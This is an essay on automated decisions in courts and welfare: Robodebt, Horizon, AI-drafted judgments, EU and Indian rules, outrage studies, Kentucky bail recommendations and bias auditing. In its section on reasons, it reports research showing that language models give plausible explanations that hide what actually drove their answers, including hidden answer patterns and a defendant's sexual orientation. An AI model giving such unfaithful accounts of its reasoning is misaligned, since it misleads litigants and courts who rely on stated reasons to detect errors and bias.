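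Australia's government used Robodebt to find welfare recipients it thought had under-reported their earnings. The software took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The software would count A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight and calculate that the person owed money. Officials then told people to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips that were years old, although the law required the government to establish the debt.

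Some people proved their case, but the scheme continued. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that several of these debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and other recipients could not cite his rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, officials cut her debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method. The government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that November. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had raised doubts about the method before the scheme began.

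In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, in cases that used evidence from the Post Office's Horizon software. Horizon reported cash shortfalls, which prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, treated as theft or false accounting. English law made these prosecutions easier. A statute had required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records, but Parliament repealed it in 1999, the year the Post Office began installing Horizon. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which built Horizon, held most of the evidence of faults in it, including a log of known errors.

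The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported the sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009. Getting the error records into court took another ten years and a joint lawsuit by 555 claimants. In December 2019, the judge found that bugs could and did create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024, and in 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

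Both episodes support Re and Solow-Niederman's third premise, that a system's output stands until somebody proves it defective. If anything, the premise is stronger for AI adjudication, because errors are harder to detect and prove. A welfare recipient could find the payslips, and sub-postmasters knew whether they had taken the money. A defendant whose risk score is two points too high has no document showing the correct score, and may not suspect that the score is wrong.

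### A judge accused of leaving the decision to AI

In August 2026 a federal judge in Nevada, Gloria Navarro, ruled that a person cannot sue a judge for damages for using AI to decide a case. The plaintiff in *Phillips v. Parlade* alleged that a state judge had relied "wholly" on AI to issue a ruling. Judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, but the plaintiff argued that a ruling with no human thought behind it is not a judicial act. Navarro held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and dismissed the case, according to Reason, an American magazine. The decision does not establish that the state judge used AI, only that the suit would fail even if the allegation were true.

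The ruling gives AI no special legal protection. The same immunity from damages claims covers judges who act maliciously or exceed their authority, and it would cover a judge who decided a case by tossing a coin. In 1978 the US Supreme Court applied it to an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. Immunity exists so that judges need not fear a lawsuit from everyone they rule against, and that purpose applies however a judge prepares an order. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes in Reason that a litigant can still object on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

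In practice, though, immunity may leave a larger gap when the complaint is about AI. A party who loses because of an ordinary legal error can usually find the error in the order, but the order won't show that the judge relied heavily on AI unless it cites an invented precedent. A lawsuit would let the plaintiff demand the judge's prompts and drafts, but immunity means it is dismissed at the outset. An appeal court examines the order and will probably uphold it if it is legally sound, even if AI wrote it. The remaining option is the disciplinary body, which can punish the judge but does not normally reopen the case.

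Requiring judges to disclose how they used AI would fill this gap better than a right to sue them. Disclosure would give the losing party the same information with far fewer drawbacks, because a right to sue would also expose judges to lawsuits from every other aggrieved litigant.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Courts give reasons partly so that the losing party can decide whether to appeal. In Wisconsin, failing to explain the reasoning behind a criminal sentence is an error in itself. A language model can formally meet that requirement within seconds, but its reasons may not reflect how it reached the result. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote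 plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but in the more recent sentencing experiments that varied a defendant's sexual orientation, no model mentioned orientation in its explanation either.

Whether a model's opacity harms an appeal depends on the ground of appeal. Suppose a model drafts a judgment that rejects a claim because the claimant missed a two-year deadline, but the deadline was really three years. The appeal court can reverse the judgment without examining the model, because the stated reason is wrong and nothing else in the judgment supports the result. Bias is harder to challenge because the stated reasons may not reveal it. Suppose a model sentences a citizen to 20 months and a foreigner to 24 for the same offence, both within the legal range. Both judgments cite the seriousness of the crime and the need for deterrence. Each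 is sound when read alone, so the foreigner has no ground of appeal.

Judges' written reasons can also omit what influenced them. In Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, yet none of them mentioned sympathy in writing. So unfaithful reasons do not by themselves make a model worse than a judge. A model can be easier to check. If a court kept the case file, the instructions and the exact version of the model, an expert could rerun the foreigner's case with the person described as a citizen and see whether the result changed. Nobody could rerun Loomis's sentencing with the COMPAS scores removed. But this test is impossible if the court keeps no records or the company withdraws the model.

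AI drafting may also weaken a check that operates before any appeal. Judges sometimes change a conclusion when they try to justify it in writing and find that they cannot. A judge who receives a result with the reasons already written never has to try. A partial safeguard would be to have the model also draft reasons for the opposite result. If both drafts are equally convincing, the judge will know that the reasons did not settle the case.

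### Current rules

The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments, fall outside this category. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible biases, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. A court that uses such a system to help make a decision about someone must tell them. Anyone seriously affected by the decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

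These rules deal with the first step of a challenge, which is knowing that the court used a tool, and should make some later steps easier. They do not give litigants other people's scores and outcomes, so a claim of bias would still depend on a regulator or a researcher. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, litigants have to rely on older law, such as data-protection rules and the right to a fair trial.

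India may go much further. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, would ban risk scores from all court processes, including scores for bail, reoffending and witness credibility, and no authority could relax the ban. The draft would also forbid decisions based on AI output alone, and any undisclosed or unexplainable system that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty. Officials would remain responsible for a plainly wrong decision even if the AI system was opaque or invented a fact.

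The ban on risk scores spares the defendant the whole burden that defeated Loomis, because it applies whether or not the score is biased. But it would also deprive Indian courts of scores that might have persuaded strict judges to release more people, as the Public Safety Assessment did in Utah. The draft also prohibits systems trained on "demonstrably biased" data, but someone would have to prove the bias. It counts a system as explainable if, on request, the system can explain its reasoning in terms a litigant can follow without technical knowledge. A language model can produce such an explanation for almost any decision, and the definition includes no test of whether the explanation is accurate.

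The Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the regulations as a draft on 24 November 2026. If India adopts them as published, courts will also have to presume in favour of responsible AI use. Anyone who refuses to permit a tool will have to record the reasons in writing. Officials will be able to use a tool's output without checking it if they record their reasons in writing.

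## Whether judges and the public criticise automated decisions less

A right to challenge a decision helps only if somebody wants to use it. Re and Solow-Niederman's fourth premise is that the scientific appearance of court software placates many people who would otherwise object. People might feel less anger at a biased algorithm than at a biased person, or accept a decision because it rests on data and so looks objective. Judges might follow software so that somebody else takes the blame when a decision goes wrong.

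Any one of these could be true without the others. A voter who thinks a risk score is nonsense may still feel little anger at it, because a formula cannot hate anyone. A judge may share that low opinion and follow the score anyway, as protection against criticism in the press.

### Less anger at a biased algorithm

Psychologists call the first effect the algorithmic outrage deficit. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies that tested it, all about hiring. In several of them, participants read about a fictional software company that hired almost no women although many had applied. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings than men, and others read that an algorithm had. They then rated their reactions from 0 to 100.

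| Average rating | Human specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 89 | 80 |
| Objective | 25 | 51 |
| Motivated by prejudice | 72 | 54 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 |
| Company liable for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 |

The first three rows come from a study of 230 people, the fourth from one of 770 and the last from one of 225.

The gap in outrage is modest. The first 240 people recruited for that study showed no significant difference, so the researchers enlarged the sample. Doing this after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely, but five further experiments found the same effect, two of them for race and one for age. The largest recruited 1,503 people in the UK and found the smallest gap, 0.26 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a random participant who read about the human would be angrier than one who read about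 the algorithm roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

Bigman and colleagues think the reason is that people see less prejudice in an algorithm. In the outrage study, participants rated the algorithm about 15.3 points less prejudiced than the specialist, and each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage:

15.3 × 0.85 ≈ 13

That is enough to explain the whole 12.3-point gap in outrage. Participants who saw equal prejudice in the specialist and the algorithm were about equally angry.

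This calculation rests on a correlation, but another experiment changed the apparent motive directly by varying who had written the algorithm. On a scale from one to seven, outrage averaged 5.85 for a human and 5.52 for an algorithm whose makers the story did not describe. It rose to 5.83, almost the same as for a human, when the makers were a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when they were a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally. Many people already suspect the police of prejudice, so a risk score trained on police records may outrage them as much as a human decision would. That is a guess, since the experiment varied the programmers and not the data.

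Making the algorithm seem human did not have the same effect. When the story gave it tastes and opinions, perceived prejudice rose from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more readily. A language model that writes like a judge might therefore seem more prejudiced than a formula without making people angrier.

Teaching people about AI may not make them angrier about algorithmic discrimination either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at discrimination by a human and by an algorithm. But participants who read about the algorithm did not differ significantly from those who read about a human in how strongly they thought the company should apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women. Although the sample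 was small, the result suggests people can be less outraged and still want the problem fixed.

### Anger at the organisation

A person who objects to a biased court usually complains about the court, not about the step in its procedure that went wrong. In one of the hiring studies, which measured this kind of anger, 458 people reported how outraged they were at the company, first after they learned who or what screened the applications, and again after they learned about the discrimination.

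| Outrage at the company | Human specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 11 | 24 |
| After learning of it | 60 | 65 |
| Increase | 49 | 41 |

Discrimination by the algorithm increased people's anger less than discrimination by the human specialist did, as the theory predicts. But people already disliked the company's use of an algorithm, and they ended up at least as angry as people were at the company with the human specialist. If the public feels the same way about courts, a court with a biased tool could face as much anger as a court with a biased judge.

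The result for legal liability is more worrying. Participants in that study, all of them men, read that rejected applicants were suing for intentional discrimination, a claim that requires proof of intent under American civil rights law. They were much less willing to hold the company liable when an algorithm had done the screening. They may have been applying the law correctly, since an algorithm has no intentions. If so, the obstacle is the requirement to prove intent. Jeffrey Ewert did not have to prove intent to win his case against Canada's prison service, because the statute he relied on required the service to take reasonable steps to keep information accurate.

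Bigman and colleagues suspect that sentencing and parole would show a similar outrage deficit, but they did not test this. Their participants were mostly bystanders. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, while the difference among women was smaller and only borderline significant. If this pattern holds in courts, defendants may be nearly as angry at a biased tool as at a biased judge but get less sympathy from everyone else. That could matter because defendants can rarely change a court's practice alone.

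### Kentucky judges and the bail recommendation

The legal scholar Harry Surden describes why a judge might follow software without believing in it. If a judge releases someone with a high risk score and that person commits a crime, the record will contain a precise number that the judge ignored. A judge who had followed the score could cite it as justification.

Some of the best evidence that judges respond to such incentives comes from Kentucky's 2011 bail law. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Before the law, a court official phoned the judge about each new arrest and could mention whether a formula rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. The law kept the same formula but added a recommendation against money bail, only for defendants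 rated low or moderate risk.

The formula gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, and a high rating began at 14. A defendant with 13 points therefore received a recommendation of leniency, while a very similar one with 14 did not. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.

Part of that jump had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for people just below the cutoff and "high" for people just above it, and those just above were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier jump leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16% of people with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is an increase of nearly 40%.

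One complication remains, because the law also made judges consider the risk rating, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the rating itself could have changed the decision. Its effect at the cutoff was at most 8.1 points, so the recommendation's own effect was at least:

6.2 − (0.20 × 8.1) ≈ 4.6 points

This is an increase of roughly 30%, so Albright puts the effect at 30% to 40% for people near the cutoff.

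The pattern also appears in cases where the formula added almost nothing to what the judge already knew. People with no risk factors who were arrested for minor offences were obviously low risk. Before the law, 66% of them avoided money bail, and the recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

### Whether the judges wanted cover

Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released person committed a crime, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended release. This fits the results, because the recommendation gave no new information about the defendant to judges who already knew the risk rating. But Albright inferred the motive from a mathematical model and did not measure what judges feared. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they had to give a reason for departing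 from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright says in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) that the recommendation may shift some of the blame for a lenient choice from the judge to the legislature. Even if this is right, voters can still criticise legislators, and may find it easier to remove them than to change the habits of many judges. In Kentucky, the protection from blame also helped defendants, because it encouraged judges to release more of them without payment.

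The recommendations may have helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score. An earlier version of the study, Albright (2024), found this gap and found that it arose mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. Albright suggested that the recommendations gave judges less political protection in racially mixed places. The 2025 version omits this analysis, so the explanation is tentative.

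If judges use algorithms to shield themselves from criticism, they should rely on them most just before an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. The judges may have been using the algorithm as an excuse, or they may simply have been afraid to release anyone who looked dangerous.

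Under either explanation, public scrutiny made judges harsher without making bail decisions noticeably better. Voters can see the mistake when a released person commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who wouldn't have committed one. This kind of criticism doesn't help a person whom a biased score wrongly marks as high risk, and it may make judges less willing to overrule the score.

Other judges decide case by case whether a risk score matters. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically, guided partly by their own moral views. If a judge agreed with the score in 60 of 100 cases and mentioned it only in those, anyone reading the decisions would think the two always agreed, and might blame the software for choices the judge would have made anyway. Esthappan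 also points out that the scores contain many measurement errors, so relying on them can damage a judge's legitimacy as well as support it.

### Whether the public accepts the excuse

Judges may wrongly expect that using an algorithm will protect them from public criticism. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the public's reaction in an experiment with 2,765 Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation or overrode its recommendation of prison. Further versions included a probation officer's advice, either alongside the algorithm's or instead of it.

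Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the judge agreed with the algorithm than when there was no advice, by about 9% of the scale. Disagreeing with the algorithm raised blame by about 6%. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm. A repeat of the experiment with 1,423 people again found no reduction in blame, and this time the small increases were not statistically significant.

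The second experiment also suggested why the excuse fails. Many participants thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgment, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. One participant wrote that judges "hold the office". When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with a lot of trust in experts blamed the judge more than people with little trust did. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about these explanations, which rest partly on correlations.

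This is good evidence against the idea that software shields judges from blame, but it doesn't refute Albright's account. Kentucky judges could believe that voters would blame them less, even if that is untrue. The recommendation they received also came from the legislature, which is easier to hold responsible than the experts who designed the experiment's algorithm. Ozer and colleagues studied a judge who was too lenient with a dangerous man, while Re and Solow-Niederman are concerned with judges who are too harsh on a group, which people might view differently.

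### Whether data make a decision look objective

In the hiring experiments, participants rated the algorithm twice as objective as the human, even though both had treated women equally badly. The algorithm's average rating was still only 51 out of 100, which doesn't show that they trusted it.

Critics of court software worry more about the choices that an appearance of objectivity can hide, such as Kentucky's cutoff. Judges there had required money bail from most defendants, and a cutoff of 4 points would have roughly matched that practice. The state chose 14 because it wanted more people released without paying. It could use data to rank defendants by risk, but it had to decide for itself how much risk to accept. Once that choice became part of a recommendation, people could easily mistake it for a finding about the defendant.

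The same problem arises when judges use language models to interpret law. In 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He proposed that judges might ask language models what such words ordinarily mean, since the models are trained on enormous amounts of everyday writing. Supporters expect this to leave less room for a judge's own preferences.

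Pruss and Allen (2025) reply in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that the choices would remain but become harder to see. Suppose a sign reads "no vehicles in the park". A judge could ask a model whether a bicycle is a vehicle, how many people would call it one, or whether a girl who rode her bike into the playground broke the rule. The answers may differ, and the model cannot determine which question the judge should have asked. Pruss and Allen describe two researchers who tried several prompts and chose one whose answers resembled an earlier survey of people. In Pruss and Allen's view, the researchers first decided which answers were correct and then worded the question to reproduce them.

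The legal scholars Andrew Coan and Harry Surden make a similar point in work that Pruss and Allen cite. They argue that wording the prompt involves most of the value judgments that judges have always faced when they interpret a law. If every court used the same prompt and model, judges would become more consistent, but the engineers who chose the training text and designed the model would make the value judgments instead.

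These are good arguments that a language model cannot make interpretation objective, but weaker evidence that anyone will think it has. Newsom said many readers would condemn his proposal as heresy, and he published it in a judicial opinion, where critics could answer it. A judge who relied on a private intuition about trampolines might have attracted no criticism. It would be more dangerous for a judge to use a model in the same way without mentioning it.

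### Evidence of distrust

Many people start out suspicious of automated decisions. In the hiring study that measured anger at the company, participants rated the acceptability of screening applications at 57 when an algorithm did it and 73 when a human specialist did. Bigman and colleagues also cite experiments in which people disliked machines making important legal, medical and military decisions, partly because machines have no feelings. These people can object to impartiality itself, because they want a judge to sympathise with the person in court and an accurate formula cannot.

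This difference can disappear when people know that a result was unfair. After participants learned that women had been getting lower ratings, they rated the hiring process as very unfair whether an algorithm (18 out of 100) or a human (20 out of 100) had done the screening. People may therefore distrust software most when they know only that an organisation uses it, and pay less attention to who made the decision once they know it was unfair.

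Judges can be just as sceptical. Most of the Pennsylvania judges Dasha Pruss interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* were concerned about racial bias in the sentencing tool they ignored. One said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot," and another worried about losing the ability to see a defendant's humanity. But these concerns were secondary reasons for ignoring the tool, and most judges wanted more data at sentencing, such as evidence on which drug programmes work best.

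Outside the courts, opponents have organised, sometimes successfully. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023) describes warnings from civil rights coalitions and cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80% of public defenders said the tools worsened racial disparities. Ozer and colleagues note that as public scrutiny increased, some places dropped their contracts for COMPAS or the policing program PredPol, or declined to sign new ones.

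Critics do not always need statistical training. The Intercept quotes Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Bail Project's work in Kentucky, on how the state's tool treated having no permanent address as a risk. Parrish-Wright's homeless clients did return to court when the organisation helped them, but the algorithm could not take this into account. Parrish-Wright could make this objection because the tool used a short list of known questions. It would be much harder to make about a language model that had read the whole case file.

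### Distrust of software and criticism of courts

These campaigns suggest that software has not placated the public. But people can object to software without objecting to what a court does with it. Suppose judges working alone jail one group 10 percentage points more often than another in similar cases, and a tool reduces the gap to 6 points. If people who object to machines making such decisions persuaded the court to abandon the tool, the gap would return to 10 points. Distrust of software would then protect the judges' bias, the reverse of what Re and Solow-Niederman feared.

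Courts may also get less credit for good results when they use software. In another of the hiring studies, a company whose practices increased the number of women it hired received less praise when an algorithm was responsible (42 points) than when a human was (51). Participants also judged the company more negatively when the algorithm was responsible (28 points, against 20 for the human). If courts are judged the same way, one that cares about its reputation would have less reason to build a tool that reduces disparities between groups, or to correct one that increases them.

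In Pennsylvania, criticism defeated a sentencing tool but left the larger complaint unanswered. Years of testimony from activists, lawyers and academics persuaded the state's sentencing commission not to let the tool show judges a risk score directly. The final version only recommends that judges order more information about people with low or high scores. Even this could have done harm, because a report can take 60 days and a person with a low score might have to wait for it in jail. One judge refused to keep people locked up "because some computer program said so".

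The campaign therefore prevented a possible harm, and some activists consider it a victory. But the weakened tool still met the legislature's 2010 order that the commission adopt one, and Pruss thinks it gave the false impression that the state had done something about mass incarceration and racial disparities in sentencing. A community group that advised on the research wanted other changes, including an end to cash bail and the release of elderly prisoners. This fits Re and Solow-Niederman's fifth premise, that promises of improvement satisfy critics, better than their fourth, since the appearance of reform may have deflected more criticism of the courts than the appearance of science did.

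Distrust can lead people to criticise a court when they hold the judge responsible for relying on the software, as participants in the drunk-driving experiment did. But the researchers had told them what the algorithm recommended and what the judge did with it. In the hiring experiments, participants learned of the discrimination as an established fact, often from an outside audit. A defendant at a bail hearing gets no such audit and may not know that the court used software. The experiments measure how people react to a bias they know about, but many people in court may never learn of the bias.

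## Whether automation makes bias easier to find and correct

People in the outrage experiments reacted to discrimination that researchers had described to them, but in a real court somebody has to find it first. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to find when software is involved. Three of them had worked on the New York bail simulation, and the fourth is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

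They start from how hard it is to prove that a person has discriminated. Someone accused of it may lie, or may not know, since people often choose automatically and construct their reasons afterwards. A court that asks a judge or an employer "what rule did you use, and why?" may get a sincere answer that is wrong.

### The argument for automated decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can, in general, work out what a program will do from its code, and that the only way to know is to run it. Their argument rests on the following steps, the last of which supporters of automation often add.

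1. The people who build a tool must choose what it predicts, which inputs it gets and which past cases it learns from, and they can keep a record of all this.
2. Anyone with a copy can change one fact about a person and run the tool again.
3. The records and the reruns together show where a disparity comes from.
4. Once somebody has found the cause, a correction applies to every later decision.

Finding the cause of a disparity involves two programs. The trainer uses past cases to produce the screener, which gives each person a score. If a bail tool marked 30% of group A and 18% of group B as high risk, for example, an auditor could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

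| Version of the tool | Group A high risk | Group B high risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the court uses it | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Same postcode entered for everyone | 28% | 19% | 9 points |
| Also retrained to predict only violent arrests | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

Postcodes account for three points of the gap and the choice of which outcome to predict accounts for four. The other five may come from real differences between the groups or from a fault the auditor has not tested. These figures can also differ if the auditor makes the changes in another order. Anyone with a running copy of the screener can standardise the postcodes, but changing the predicted outcome requires the trainer and the original data.

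Nobody can examine a judge's decisions this way. Software can also expose bias in the judges who use it, because good records show when a judge overruled the tool. Researchers could detect Virginia judges' unequal refusals to follow recommendations only because the state recorded each recommendation on a worksheet. Comparing the worksheets with the sentences showed which jail terms went against a recommendation.

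The argument fits language models less well. Researchers can easily rerun altered cases on them, as paired tests show, but a court that buys access to a commercial model normally gets neither the trainer nor the training text. Without these, the court can detect that rural defendants receive longer sentences but will struggle to find out why.

### What the argument requires

Kleinberg and colleagues don't think any of these benefits will come automatically. They want the law to make developers store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

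Besides storage and access, correcting bias requires that someone have a reason to look for it and that the tool's owner be obliged to act on the findings. Courts and governments have met these conditions unevenly.

| Condition | A case where it held | A case where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone keeps the records | Broward County kept scores that reporters could match to later arrests | The EU has postponed its logging rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 |
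| Outsiders can get access | Idaho opened the data behind its pretrial scores by law | Malaysia has not published its sentencing formula |
| Someone has the motive and means to look | 555 sub-postmasters sued together over Horizon | A defendant at a bail hearing has the motive but only one case |
| The owner has to act | A statute obliged Canada's prison service to check its tools | Nothing made Broward County use the separate COMPAS test for women |

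Nobody seems to have counted how often courts meet all four conditions, but few of the best-known tools meet them. COMPAS in Broward County came close, but neither Northpointe nor the county was obliged to change anything in response to ProPublica's audit.

Legislatures can easily require a tool to keep logs, but it is harder to give anyone a motive to read them. The vendor has the data but risks losing customers if it finds a bias, and the court that bought the tool would have to admit a mistake. One option is to assign the review to a body that loses nothing by finding faults, such as a public defender's office or an independent regulator, and to fund the statisticians it needs.

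### Corrections and what they cost

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) observe in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that research on algorithmic fairness has largely focused on designing algorithms. Designers therefore have many corrections to choose from.

Deleting group membership from the inputs is the easiest correction and usually the safest legally. But it leaves proxies in place and can prevent a tool from detecting bias in other data. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm needs data on applicants' race to detect that these students later get better grades than their letters suggested, and to adjust for it.

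A program used in court could also correct for biased ratings. Suppose probation officers rate how cooperative each defendant is and give foreigners two points less than citizens for the same behaviour. A program given each defendant's nationality can learn that a foreigner rated five attends hearings as reliably as a citizen rated seven. A program without that information treats all defendants rated five alike. This correction works only if the outcome being predicted is recorded fairly. If the program predicts breaches of probation, and the same officers report foreigners for breaches they would overlook in citizens, the low ratings will look accurate.

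It may also be unlawful. Much of discrimination law exists to stop decision-makers from considering race, and Kleinberg and colleagues say the law is not entirely clear even in their example, which uses race to undo a bias.

Reweighting leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each past case counts during training. Suppose the records contain 500 people from each group, and judges jailed 55% of group A and 45% of group B. If group had made no difference, 250 people in each group would have gone to jail. Each case therefore gets the weight

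weight = number expected if group made no difference / number in the records

| | Cases in the records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, jailed | 275 | 0.91 | 250 |
| Group A, released | 225 | 1.11 | 250 |
| Group B, jailed | 225 | 1.11 | 250 |
| Group B, released | 275 | 0.91 | 250 |

In the weighted data, membership of group A is no longer correlated with jail, so using an address as a stand-in for group membership does less to improve the program's predictions. Designers need to know each person's group only during training. The finished tool is therefore easier to defend in court than one that uses a defendant's race as an input, though someone could still challenge the use of race in building it.

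The weights overcorrect if the groups' cases were not alike. If group A faced more serious charges, for example, part of the ten-point gap was justified, and the weights remove that part too. Designers can avoid this by calculating separate weights for serious and minor charges. They then have to judge whether prosecutors charged the two groups fairly, and they cannot settle that with a formula.

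Changing the predicted outcome, say from any arrest to arrest for violence, carries the least legal risk because it uses no information about group membership. But it makes predictions less accurate, because violent arrests are rarer and harder to predict. The law may also limit which outcomes a tool can usefully predict. In New York, a tool that predicted violence would have measured a risk that judges were not allowed to consider when setting bail.

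Setting different cutoffs for different groups is the most direct way to reduce a disparity, and in the New York simulation it reduced accuracy very little. It is also the correction most likely to be illegal in the United States, where the Constitution lets government treat people differently by race only for compelling reasons. Congress has banned race-specific cutoffs on employment tests since 1991. Courts have been more willing to allow adjustments for sex, as Eric Loomis's failed appeal shows.

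The simplest way to correct bias in a language model is to tell it to be fair. This takes one line in the prompt and is unlikely to be illegal, but it may not work well. In the sentencing experiment on sexual orientation, adding general legal principles to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it. An instruction could also create false confidence, because it may change how a model writes about a group without changing the sentence it recommends.

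### Using data against the courts

Defendants and their lawyers can also use software to look for bias in human decisions. American law long gave them little reason to, because in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) the US Supreme Court required a defendant to prove intentional racial bias in their own case, and statistics about the whole system were not enough. California rejected that rule in its Racial Justice Act of 2020. A defendant there can rely on evidence that prosecutors sought heavier charges, or courts imposed heavier sentences, than in similar cases in the same county. The state later extended the law to people already convicted.

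A claim starts with facts that indicate a "substantial likelihood" of a violation. The defence then asks prosecutors for data, and a judge holds a hearing. This takes statistical skill that many public defenders cannot afford. Redo.io, a Californian non-profit, tries to supply it. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026), its founder describes the system and estimates that it does for free in an hour what would otherwise take weeks or months and cost thousands of dollars.

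Redo.io holds the records of about 95,000 people in California's prisons, which it obtained through the state's public-records law. A lawyer first selects comparable cases, such as robberies in Contra Costa County with extra prison time for using a gun, and can exclude people with earlier violent convictions. Ordinary software then calculates the statistics, because language models often get them wrong. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, only writes up the results.

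Suppose 60 of 150 non-White prisoners in the selected cases received the extra time, compared with 25 of 100 White prisoners. Redo.io would report three figures:

relative risk = (60/150) / (25/100) = 1.6

odds ratio = (60 × 75) / (90 × 25) = 2.0

χ² = 250 × (60 × 75 − 90 × 25)² / (150 × 100 × 85 × 165) ≈ 6.0

Non-White prisoners were 1.6 times as likely as White prisoners to receive the extra time. The odds ratio of 2.0 compares odds of 60 to 90 with odds of 25 to 75, and it exaggerates the difference if a reader mistakes it for a ratio of probabilities. The chi-square value means a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if race and the extra time were unrelated. A judge who sees 1.6 and 2.0 side by side needs an explanation of why they differ, which the language model is meant to provide.

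To evaluate the model, Komarla generated 30 reports and had people with training in statistics score them from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini scored each report 15 times.

| What the report had to do | Human score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute disparities to the system, not to a group's criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explain the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Explain statistical significance | 0.84 | 0.89 |
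| Reconcile the different statistics | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Explain whether the sample was adequate (odds ratio) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall average | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The reports were weakest on sample size, which opposing lawyers are likely to attack first. They scored perfectly on attribution, but the prompt told the model to blame systemic factors before it had seen any results, so a prosecutor could fairly object that the explanation came from the instructions and not from the data.

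A more basic problem is that a sample report in the paper may have mistaken a milder sentence for a harsher one. The report found that Hispanic prisoners were more likely than White ones to have a sentence of type "DSL" and concluded that this disfavoured them. In California's prison records, DSL normally stands for the determinate sentencing law and means an ordinary fixed term, while the other types in the database include third-strike and life sentences. None of the six main scoring criteria covered whether a report had understood which outcome was worse.

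The data also have gaps. They include only people in prison, so anyone who got probation is missing. If judges gave probation to White defendants with less serious cases, the White prisoners in the database would be those with more serious cases, and the comparison would understate the bias. Charging records are scattered among county agencies, which makes claims about prosecutors harder to support than claims about sentences. The prison agency also refuses to release prisoners' COMPAS scores to the public, citing privacy law. ProPublica needed such scores for its audit in Florida.

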